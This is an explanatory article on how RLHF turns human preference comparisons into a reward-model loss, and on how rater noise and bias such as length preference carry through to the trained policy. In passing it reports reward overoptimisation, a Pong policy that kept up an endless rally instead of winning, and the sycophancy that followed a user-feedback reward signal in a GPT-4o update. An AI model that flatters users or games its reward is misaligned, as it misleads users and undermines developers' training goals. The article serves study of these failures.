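# How human preference data becomes a training loss in RLHF, and how bias and noise in it reach the trained model

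## Raters, reward models and policies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Before this, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that this objective differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Nobody knows how to write the second objective as a formula, but people can choose the better of two answers, often with less effort than writing a good one would take. RLHF turns many such choices into a numerical score and then trains the model to write answers that score well.

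Raters make some random errors when they choose between answers, and other errors come from a consistent preference for a feature, such as length, that has little to do with the quality of the answer. The reward model learns from both kinds of error, and the policy is then trained on its scores. How much the errors affect the final policy depends on how both models are trained.

### The three stages

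A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and a response is what the model writes back. A rater is a person, usually a paid contractor, who compares or scores responses. The policy is the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over the responses it could write to a prompt.

Developers normally begin by training the model on examples of good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step and count it as the first of three. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which describes training models to summarise Reddit posts, starts its numbering after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model then serves as the reference policy, and later training limits how far the model can move from it.

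In stage one, raters compare responses. Stiennon and colleagues gathered summaries of each post from the current policy, the initial policy, the post's own author and various baseline models, and sent them to raters in pairs. Each judgement produces a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label marking the one the rater chose. The team released 64,832 of these comparisons. Other projects get more information each time a rater reads a prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, raters picked the best of four responses. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. Pairs from the same ranking are correlated, and when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted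 in a single pass through the data. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together in one training step.

The second stage trains the reward model, a network that gives each response a single score. Developers usually build it from a fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts text, with one that outputs a number. The training loss is large when the rejected response scores above the chosen one. Stiennon and colleagues interpret the difference between two scores as the log odds that a rater would prefer the first response, so adding ten to every score would leave every prediction unchanged.

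The reward model's score is the learned reward, and the quality it is meant to represent is the true reward. Nobody can observe the true reward directly, so experiments often use a second, larger reward model in its place. Ranking accuracy is a more limited check. It is the share of held-out preference pairs that the reward model orders as the raters did. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Ranking accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out raters and 72.4% for the raters whose labels were used in training. The reward model had therefore learned mostly what these raters had in common, though they all came from one contractor pool.

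The third stage trains the policy. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm in this early work was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far any single update can move the policy. Raters take no part in this stage. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model had to score whatever responses the policy produced. Developers can then send new responses to raters and repeat the process.

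The method worked well enough to become standard. In the summarisation experiments, raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with it to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training.

### The objective and its exact solution

In stage three the policy pays a charge for moving away from the reference policy. The charge uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, take the responses the policy actually writes, and average the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's probability. If the two distributions match, the result is zero. For a response y to a prompt x, with learned reward r(x, y), training tries to maximise

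J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy, and E the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The second term is the KL penalty and β is its weight. A policy that has made some response ten times likelier than the reference policy would pays about 2.3β for it whenever it writes that response. A smaller β makes departures cheaper, and so means stronger optimisation.

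Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, even if the reward is perfect. The second reason applies only because the reward is imperfect. Past some point, more optimisation raises the learned reward while the true reward falls, which is known as overoptimisation.

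The objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it in this form:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Under the optimal policy, π_opt, the probability of each response is its probability under the reference policy times the exponential of its reward over β, divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Writing r as β · log exp(r/β) and combining it with the penalty turns the objective for each prompt into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

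Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. Computing Z(x) requires a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible, so developers train toward the solution with PPO or a similar algorithm.

The division by β inside the exponential matters most for errors. For any two responses A and B, the formula multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, and A scores higher by just 0.1:

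| β | Factor on the odds of A | A's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 99.3% |

The same gap in score shifts the odds slightly in the first row and nearly determines the response in the last. The formula treats a gap that reflects quality the same as one that reflects a mistake. If the reward model overrates a response by ε, the odds of that response against a correctly scored one increase by a factor of exp(ε/β), whatever the cause of the error.

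A real network may also be unable to represent the exact solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the case where every response is either valid or invalid. The exact solution multiplies the probabilities of all valid responses by the same factor, so it preserves the variety among them. If a policy cannot represent that solution, then as β shrinks, any gain in its share of valid responses eventually outweighs closeness to the reference policy, and the easiest way to get that gain is to repeat a few safe responses. This is a qualitative prediction, but if it is right, a small β reduces variety in practice even where the exact solution would preserve it.

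### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling also applies this pressure, but without training the policy. The reference policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With N = 1, this is the same as sampling from the reference policy, and a larger N selects more strongly for high scores. Researchers like the method because they can vary the pressure by changing N.

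To compare best-of-N sampling with reinforcement learning, researchers need to know how far it moves from the reference policy. Many papers gave the KL divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.64 for N = 4 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this expression is an upper bound and can be far too high. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible outputs, equally likely. The true divergence for this model never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close to exact when the N samples are very unlikely to repeat one another, as is often the case with long responses.

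The same paper shows that, when the reward model scores both, the selected response can beat a fresh one from the reference policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 80% for N = 4. Intuitively, the fresh response is one of N + 1 draws from the same source, and each is equally likely to be the best.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it chooses a response that leads by 0.001 as surely as one that leads by 10. A small error in the reward model can therefore change which response is chosen when the top candidates are close in quality, but not when one is clearly ahead.

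### Noise and bias

Label noise is random error in labels, while rater bias is systematic error that favors some feature other than the intended quality. Even when they make the same number of labels wrong, they can affect the trained model very differently.

Given 100 pairs of equally good answers that differ in length, raters with no preference about length would choose the longer answer about 50 times. Flipping 20 of those labels at random would change roughly ten from the longer answer to the shorter and ten the other way, so the split would stay near 50:50. Changing 20 labels from the shorter answer to the longer would make the split about 70:30.

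With so few labels, even the random case can mislead, because chance alone typically moves the split by about five percentage points. At 10,000 labels, that falls to half a point. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics involved, show that the error of the fitted scores shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the assumed model of how raters choose is correct. A hundred times the data therefore cuts the random error to a tenth. But the biased set still splits 7,000 to 3,000, so the extra data only strengthens the evidence from which the reward model learns to reward length.

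If score differences stand for log odds, a 70:30 split in favour of the longer of two equally good answers becomes a score gap of log(70/30), or about 0.85. If the reference policy writes both answers equally often, the exact solution gives an optimal policy that writes the longer one 2.3 times as often as the shorter at β = 1, and about 4,800 times as often at β = 0.1.

Random labeling errors also shrink the score gap between better and worse answers. If careful raters would prefer the better answer 90% of the time, flipping a fifth of the labels at random lowers that to 74% and cuts the gap from 2.2 to about 1.05. The better answer still scores higher. More data averages away the accidental preferences that noise creates, but even unlimited data does not restore the full gap.

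Overall accuracy can hide this kind of bias. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved a summary, then checked how often their larger reward model preferred the improved version. It did so 82.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a separate group of human evaluators. When the edits also made the summary shorter, the reward model's rate fell to 62.6% and the evaluators' to 76.4%. The evaluators' rate may have fallen partly because those improvements were harder to see. The reward model's larger drop shows a bias toward length beyond the evaluators' own, so fitting a reward model can add to any bias already in the labels.

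### Human preferences in 2025 and 2026

Human choices are now one source of reward among several. OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The report describes supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning on many reward signals with different weights. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. The withdrawn update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the model's tendency to flatter and agree. If the signals simply add up, a bias in one of them enters r in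 proportion to its weight, and β then acts on it as before.

OpenAI did not say how many of its signals come from people. The main alternatives are automatic checks, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known result, and AI graders, which are language models that judge responses in place of a rater. Lambert, a practitioner, explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that automatic checks can also produce preference pairs without a rater, with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. The mathematics of stage three does not depend on that balance. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same exact solution for human-preference rewards and automatically checked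 ones; only the source of r differs. The reward from an automatic check that wrongly passes an answer therefore enters the same exponential as the reward from a rater's taste for length.

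## From comparisons to a loss function, 1927 to 2017

The statistics behind the reward model are much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered how to measure qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of a piece of handwriting. People can say which of two specimens is better, but the same observer may judge the same pair differently on another occasion. Thurstone used this inconsistency to estimate how far apart the specimens are on a scale. They are far apart if an observer picks one of them 95% of the time, and close together if the figure is 55%.

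### A hidden score plus an error

Thurstone supposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. The impressions scatter around a most common value, which is the specimen's place on the scale. In a comparison the observer gets one impression of each specimen and names the higher. In modern notation, an option A with score r(A) makes the impression r(A) + ε_A, where ε_A is a random error, and the observer chooses A over B when

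r(A) + ε_A > r(B) + ε_B

Models like this are called random utility models. The scores are fixed, and all the inconsistency in choices comes from the errors. The probability of choosing A over B is the probability that ε_B − ε_A is less than r(A) − r(B), so once we assume a distribution for the errors, we can convert a difference in scores into a share of choices, and back.

Thurstone used the normal distribution. The simplest version of his law gives every specimen the same spread of error, and he recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". The Bradley-Terry model has a logistic curve in its place. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Luce derived it in 1959 from an axiom about choice. Each option has a positive strength, and the chance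 that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. With r as the logarithm of strength, this becomes

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Thurstone's scheme produces the same formula if the errors follow an extreme value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a normal one.

The two models usually fit data about equally well, according to Hamilton and colleagues. They differ most where nearly all observers agree. When the share of observers who prefer one item rises from 70% to 99%, the estimated gap between the two items grows by a factor of 4.4 with normal errors and 5.4 with the logistic curve.

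### The likelihood, the loss and the gradient

Fitting a reward model means working backwards from choices to scores. Suppose n raters compare A with B, k of them choose A, and d stands for the gap r(A) − r(B). If the raters choose independently, the probability of their labels is

σ(d)^k · σ(−d)^(n−k)

This is the likelihood, and the best-fitting gap makes it as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Each label then contributes one term:

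loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Added up over all preference pairs, this is the standard loss for a reward model.

For a single pair, the loss is lowest where the slope of the log-likelihood, k − n·σ(d), is zero. This happens when σ(d) equals the observed share k/n, so the fitted gap is log(k/(n − k)). If 7 of 10 raters choose A, the gap is log(7/3), or about 0.85. The average loss per label is then 0.61, compared with 0.69 for a gap of zero, and it can't fall further because three raters disagreed with the other seven.

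If all 10 choose A, no finite gap fits best. The loss per label is 0.127 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for finite scores, which Ford published in 1957. However the options are split into two groups, at least one option in each group must have beaten an option in the other.

RLHF data break this condition nearly everywhere, since a typical preference pair has only one label, which is unanimous by default. The gaps stay finite in practice because the reward model can't adjust each response's score separately. When its last layer is linear, as Liu and colleagues point out, the loss is equivalent to logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The same weights apply to every pair, so a change that widens one gap tends to worsen the fit on other pairs. A network large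 enough to order every training pair correctly could still inflate its scores without limit, unless its developers penalise large weights or stop training early.

Training changes the network's weights step by step, following the gradient of the loss. For one preference pair the gradient is

−σ(r(rejected) − r(chosen)) · (∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected))

A step against this gradient raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's. The factor in front scales the pair's contribution to the update and equals the probability the reward model gave to the rejected response being preferred.

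| Score of chosen minus rejected | Probability given to the rater's choice | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A pair that the model orders contrary to the label by 3 points pulls twenty times as hard as one that it orders in agreement with the label by 3. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs where the model and the label disagree, which is useful when the model is mistaken, but it concentrates just as hard when the rater made the mistake. The fitted gap is the point where the pulls balance. In the example with ten raters, seven labels each pull the gap up by 0.3 and three each pull it down by 0.7, for a total of 2.1 in each direction.

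Adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt also leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts. So if an answer to one prompt scores 4 and an answer to another scores 2, we can't tell from the scores which answer is better. The constants don't change the optimal policy under the KL penalty, because they cancel against Z(x).

The logistic curve has a fixed steepness, so scores are measured in units of the raters' error, much as Thurstone used the spread of impressions as his unit. The gap between two scores therefore measures how reliably raters tell the answers apart, which can differ from how much better one answer is. Nearly every rater will prefer a response to the same response with an obvious spelling mistake. If only 7 in 10 prefer a sound medical answer to a subtly dangerous one, the spelling mistake produces the larger gap, and training pushes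 the policy harder to avoid the mistake than to avoid the dangerous answer.

### Four assumptions about raters

Giving each response one score makes sense if raters want roughly the same thing. Thurstone extended his law from one observer to a group on the condition that the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. If half the raters always prefer a terse answer and the other half always prefer a full one, the fitted difference between the two scores is zero, as it would be if nobody could tell the answers apart.

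The loss also assumes that errors are the same size for every pair and every rater. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives a counterexample with three specimens, A, B and C, in which the spread of impressions grows by half from each specimen to the next. The gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B, yet observers split 71 to 29 on both pairs because C is so much harder to judge. The Bradley-Terry model would give both pairs the same gap, 0.90. In RLHF, a long technical answer may well be harder to judge in the same way, in which case its fitted advantages would be too small. The loss also gives careless and careful raters' labels equal weight, so careless raters narrow the fitted gap just as randomly flipped labels do.

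Giving each answer a single score also forces choices to be transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. The Bradley-Terry model goes further and makes the odds multiply, so if A is favored 2 to 1 over B and B is favored 3 to 1 over C, A must be favored 6 to 1 over C. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites work against transitivity going back to 1954. Even a consistent rater can produce a cycle. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for brevity, and a rater always picks the answer that is ahead on two of the three qualities. This rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each answer wins once and loses once, so the model fits three equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair, though the rater always makes the same choice.

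Luce's axiom supplies the remaining assumption, that the odds between two options do not depend on which others are available. This matters when raters pick the best of several responses, as in some early language-model work. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B, and a developer adds a near copy of B. Raters who prefer A still choose it, and the rest split evenly between B and its copy, giving shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. The fitted gap between A and B is now log 2, or 0.69, although raters comparing only those two would still split evenly. Luce himself expected problems with complex choices, where people first sort the options into categories and then choose within one.

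Ye and colleagues add perfect rationality to the list of unrealistic assumptions. That seems too strong, since the model's error term already allows for inconsistent choices, though it restricts the form the inconsistency can take. More usefully, they distinguish two ways the fit can go wrong. Either no scores could reproduce the raters' choices, or suitable scores exist but the network cannot represent them. In both cases, more data brings the fit closer to the best available approximation, which is still wrong. They train a second, more flexible model of the choices and use it to reduce the variance of the score estimates. On a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, 77–81% of the resulting responses won against those from existing methods. Their theorem shows a gain from lower variance, but the part of the policy's shortfall caused by the misfit stays the same.

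### Learning from clips of behaviour

*Paired Comparisons*, a later review by Bradley, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the main uses of such models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the Bradley-Terry model to train neural networks that controlled simulated robots and played Atari video games. Raters watched two clips, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the one in which better things happened. They could also call a tie, which counted as half a choice for each clip, or say they couldn't tell, in which case the team left the pair out.

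The reward network assigned a reward to each moment of a clip, and the clip's score was the sum of these rewards. The loss was the one derived above, with these sums in place of single scores. Summing lets one judgement about a whole clip inform the reward for each moment in it, and the reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward at every moment.

Christiano and colleagues modified the formula to allow for slips. The logistic curve approaches certainty as the gap grows, but people press the wrong button now and then even when the better clip is obvious. The team therefore assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random:

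P(clip 1 chosen) = 0.9 · σ(d) + 0.05

The prediction always stays between 5% and 95%, which reduces the effect on training of labels that contradict a confident model. If the chosen clip scores 6 points below the rejected one, the gradient with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of nearly 1 under the plain loss and about 0.04 under the modified loss.

The team also trained an ensemble of reward networks, usually three, each on its own random resample of the comparisons, and averaged their normalised outputs. They sent raters the pairs of clips on which the networks' predictions differed most. They called this a crude way to choose pairs, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

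These tasks had a known true reward, such as the game's score, so the team could measure how much human error hurt learning. They compared human labels with synthetic ones from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, which used 700 human labels each, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. One four-legged robot learned better from human labels, apparently because the instructions asked raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright. On most of the Atari games, which used 5,500 human labels each, training on human labels worked as well as training on the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer synthetic labels. The team suggested that slips, inconsistency between raters and uneven timing of the labels caused the shortfall. These estimates are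 rough, because each human result comes from one run, while the synthetic results average three or five, and on two robot tasks the rater was one of the researchers.

Correct labels can still produce a bad policy if they come from behaviour the policy no longer shows. In one set of experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward network only on comparisons gathered at the start. The program supplied every label, so all of them were correct. As the policy learned, it reached situations that the early comparisons did not cover, where the network had captured only part of the true reward. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept up the same rally endlessly. The team concluded that raters have to keep supplying comparisons while the policy trains.

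### Do people judge by summed reward?

Adding up the reward within a clip relies on the assumption that people judge clips by that total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, using two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the scrape is penalized within the clip, so the total reward is higher for the car that is about to crash, though most people would presumably choose the other clip.

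Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (summed reward + V(end))

where V is the total reward that the best possible play would collect from that point on. Perfect play has zero regret. The car heading for the wall has a great deal, because its prospects collapse between the start of the clip and the end. The regret model keeps the logistic curve and the loss, and puts negative regret in the place of the summed reward.

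The choice also affects whether comparisons can determine the arbitrary constant. Under the summed-reward model they cannot, because adding the same amount to every step's reward raises the totals of two equal-length clips equally. Yet the constant can reverse a task. If a policy loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, it should hurry, but if it gains 1 point per step, it should never arrive. Christiano and colleagues had removed variable-length episodes from their tasks because the moment an episode ends gives away information about the goal, and this also kept the constant from affecting their results.

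To test the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, with gains and losses in dollars. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Assigning 50% to each option gives a loss of 0.69. The summed-reward model reached 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of 54% and 57%, respectively. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, preferences still followed the change in prospects from the start of a clip to its end, which the summed-reward model does not account for.

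With roughly 20 to 90 preferences, policies trained with the regret model reached near-optimal play more often than those trained with the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal play. If anything, the test favored summed reward, because the team had gathered a second batch of comparisons purely to help that model. Without that batch, the summed-reward policies did worse than random play.

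This is good evidence about one small game whose rules the raters had just learned. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise good play, and Knox and colleagues accept that this assumption holds less well where people lack expertise. Instructions probably matter too. Christiano and colleagues told their raters to judge only what they saw in the clip and to ignore how the player had got into its situation, which pushes people toward judging by summed reward.

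The objection applies to language models only in some cases. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives conditions under which the two preference models make identical predictions: actions have predictable results, both clips start from the same situation, and both run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet all three conditions if the conversation ends there. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either preference model, and that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to learn with. The difference between the two returns in longer conversations. A rater who counts only what a response contains will mark down a clarifying question because it delivers little by itself, while a rater who considers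 where the conversation is heading may prefer it to a hasty answer.

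## How often raters disagree, and what random error does to the loss

The standard loss uses every label as given, so it matters a lot how often labels are wrong. Stiennon and colleagues had a particular reason to find out, because the 2019 project on fine-tuning language models from preferences had produced summaries that its raters liked but its researchers thought were fairly poor. The two groups were judging different things.

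To avoid a repeat, the team compared many summaries themselves before writing any instructions. During paid training, new raters were told immediately, for some pairs, which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before each comparison, raters wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean without seeing the post, which brought out ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. Most pairs went to a single rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool so the team could measure agreement.

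### Agreement rates from 2020 to 2022

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites comparable figures from two 2022 projects: Ouyang and colleagues' work on instruction following, and Bai and colleagues' work at Anthropic. Bai and colleagues also released HH-RLHF, a public dataset of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Project | Whose choices | Agreement |
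|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Rater and researcher, summaries from one supervised model | 77% ± 2% |
| | Two researchers, same kind of summaries | 73% ± 4% |
| | Rater and researcher, estimate for all training data | 73% ± 3% |
| | Two raters, training data | 72% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two raters who supplied training labels | 72.6% ± 1.5% |
| Bai and colleagues | Rater and researcher | About 63% |

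Random guessing would give 50% agreement. The raters in the summarisation project seem to agree with the researchers more than the researchers agree with each other, but the margins are one standard error, so the difference could easily be chance. The team left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, which probably raises the agreement rates a little.

Agreement depended heavily on the pair. Raters agreed with researchers about 65% of the time when the least proficient raters compared two summaries from the same trained policy, and about 85% of the time when the best raters judged an easy comparison. Researchers agreed with each other 65% to 80% of the time over a similar range of difficulty, and about 95% of the time when they had discussed the comparisons. If pairs from one trained policy are the hardest to judge, labels may get noisier as developers repeat the RLHF cycle.

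### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose each pair has a right answer, and two raters each find it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

At 73% agreement, p is about 0.84, and roughly one label in six is wrong. When a rater and a researcher have different accuracies, p and s, the formula becomes ps + (1 − p)(1 − s). Anthropic's 63% agreement is therefore compatible with different rater error rates. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the raters' labels were wrong. If both groups were equally accurate, about 24% of the raters' labels were wrong.

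The calculation only works if every pair has a right answer. Suppose everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and the other 54% are toss-ups between equally good responses. Two raters will agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the toss-ups, which again makes 73%, yet nobody has made a mistake. The two explanations imply different limits for a reward model. If 16% of labels are errors, a perfect model would order 84% of held-out pairs as the raters did, but if the disagreement comes from toss-ups, no model can beat 73%. The reward model of Ouyang and colleagues scored 72.4% on raters whose labels it was trained on, and it is hard to tell from that number alone whether it could have improved much.

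A result from the summarisation project helps separate rater error from toss-ups. Where Stiennon and colleagues had enough shared comparisons, they took the majority choice of three raters, and agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If everyone makes independent errors at the rate implied by 72% agreement, the majority should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. If all the disagreement came from pairs on which raters choose at random, the majority choice would be random too, and agreement would stay at 72%. The observed 77% is close to the first prediction, so people probably did lean one way on most disputed pairs. The minority may not have been wrong, though, because a taste shared by five people in six would produce the same numbers. Agreement rates also miss shared mistakes, because raters who are wrong in the same way agree with each other and look accurate.

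The team usually collected only one label per pair, to cover more pairs. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, treat such a label as a single draw from the pair's underlying split in preferences. They calculate that estimating the split to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take 35 labels for a 90:10 split and 97 for an even one, which would be too expensive to collect for every pair.

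Majority labels also change what the scores mean. If 90% of raters favour one answer, the majority of three raters picks it 97% of the time, so training on majority labels gives a score gap of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for single labels. Keeping all three labels as separate comparisons also reduces the random error, but leaves the gap at 2.2.

### What random flips do to scores

Some disagreement is already part of the Bradley-Terry model, in which raters often differ over close pairs and rarely over lopsided ones. A flip is an additional error, such as a misclick, that is equally likely on any pair. Suppose a share p of careful raters would choose A over B, and each label then has a probability ε of coming out reversed. The share of labels that favour A is

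q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

In the earlier example, with p at 90% and ε at 20%, this gives a q of 74%. If fewer than half the labels flip, q stays on the same side of one half as p, so with enough data the two answers keep their order.

The gaps do not all shrink by the same factor, however:

| Careful raters who choose A | Labels for A after 20% flips | True gap | Fitted gap |
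|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

No fitted gap can exceed log 4, about 1.39, however bad the worse answer is. In the true scores, a flaw that 99% of raters would reject counts about eleven times as much as one that 60% would reject, but after the flips it counts less than six times as much. Reducing β does not restore the original ratio, because it magnifies every gap equally. The shrinkage matters when the policy has to weigh a serious flaw against several small ones. It hardly matters under strong optimisation when two answers differ in just one respect, since at β = 0.1 even a gap of 1.05 multiplies the odds of the better answer by more than 30,000.

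Random flips also make each label less informative. If a fraction ε of labels are flipped, the gap between the preferred response's share of labels and 50% shrinks to 1 − 2ε times its original size. Detecting a slight preference then takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many when 20% are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

Noisy labels still carry information. By the same calculation, a label from a rater who is right 65% of the time carries about a fifth as much information as one from a rater who is right 84% of the time. That may be why Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made their reward models less accurate. Their models learned less from low-confidence labels than from confident ones, but keeping those labels was better than dropping them, and removing the raters with the poorest agreement didn't help. On HH-RLHF, however, Lin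 and colleagues got better policies by dropping pairs with small differences in learned reward. Whether filtering helps may depend on how noisy the discarded pairs are.

### Losses that allow for flips

If the flip rate ε is known, the loss can account for it. The model's predicted share of labels for the chosen response becomes (1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d), where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. Fitting this prediction to a 74:26 split with ε = 0.2 recovers the original 90:10 split. Christiano and colleagues' allowance for slips amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

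Label smoothing is more common. It replaces each label with a mixture of the label and its reverse:

(1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) + ε · L(rejected, chosen)

Here L(chosen, rejected) is the standard loss, and L(rejected, chosen) is the same loss with the label reversed. When a pair has only one label, the standard loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, but the smoothed loss is lowest at a gap of log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 for ε = 0.2. Beyond that point, it pulls the scores back together. Smoothing therefore stops the model from becoming very confident from one label, but it does not correct for flipped labels. On the 74:26 data, it gives a fitted share of 64% and a gap of 0.59, which are further from the true values than the standard loss's estimates.

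Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss where smoothing adds it:

((1 − ε) · L(chosen, rejected) − ε · L(rejected, chosen)) / (1 − 2ε)

This works because the loss for the wrong label cancels on average. A label stays correct with probability 1 − ε and flips with probability ε, and a flip swaps the two losses in the formula. In the average over both cases, the loss for the wrong label therefore has weights −ε(1 − ε) and +ε(1 − ε), which sum to zero. The loss for the correct label has weight (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, so dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves exactly the loss that clean labels would have given.

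| Loss, with ε = 0.2 | Fitted gap on 74:26 data (true gap 2.20) | Best gap for a pair with one label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.05 | No limit |
| Flips built into the prediction | 2.20 | No limit |
| Label smoothing | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Unbiased loss | 2.20 | No limit |

In this example, the loss with flips built into the prediction still has its lowest point at the right gap, although, as Ray Chowdhury and colleagues object, it does not reproduce the clean loss on average.

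The unbiased loss equals the standard loss minus ε/(1 − 2ε) times the score gap, so at ε = 0.2 each label adds a constant one third to the gradient pushing its pair's scores apart, however far apart they already are. Contrary labels on similar pairs have to balance this push. Without them, the loss falls without limit as the gap grows, and a large network that can memorise individual pairs might inflate their scores.

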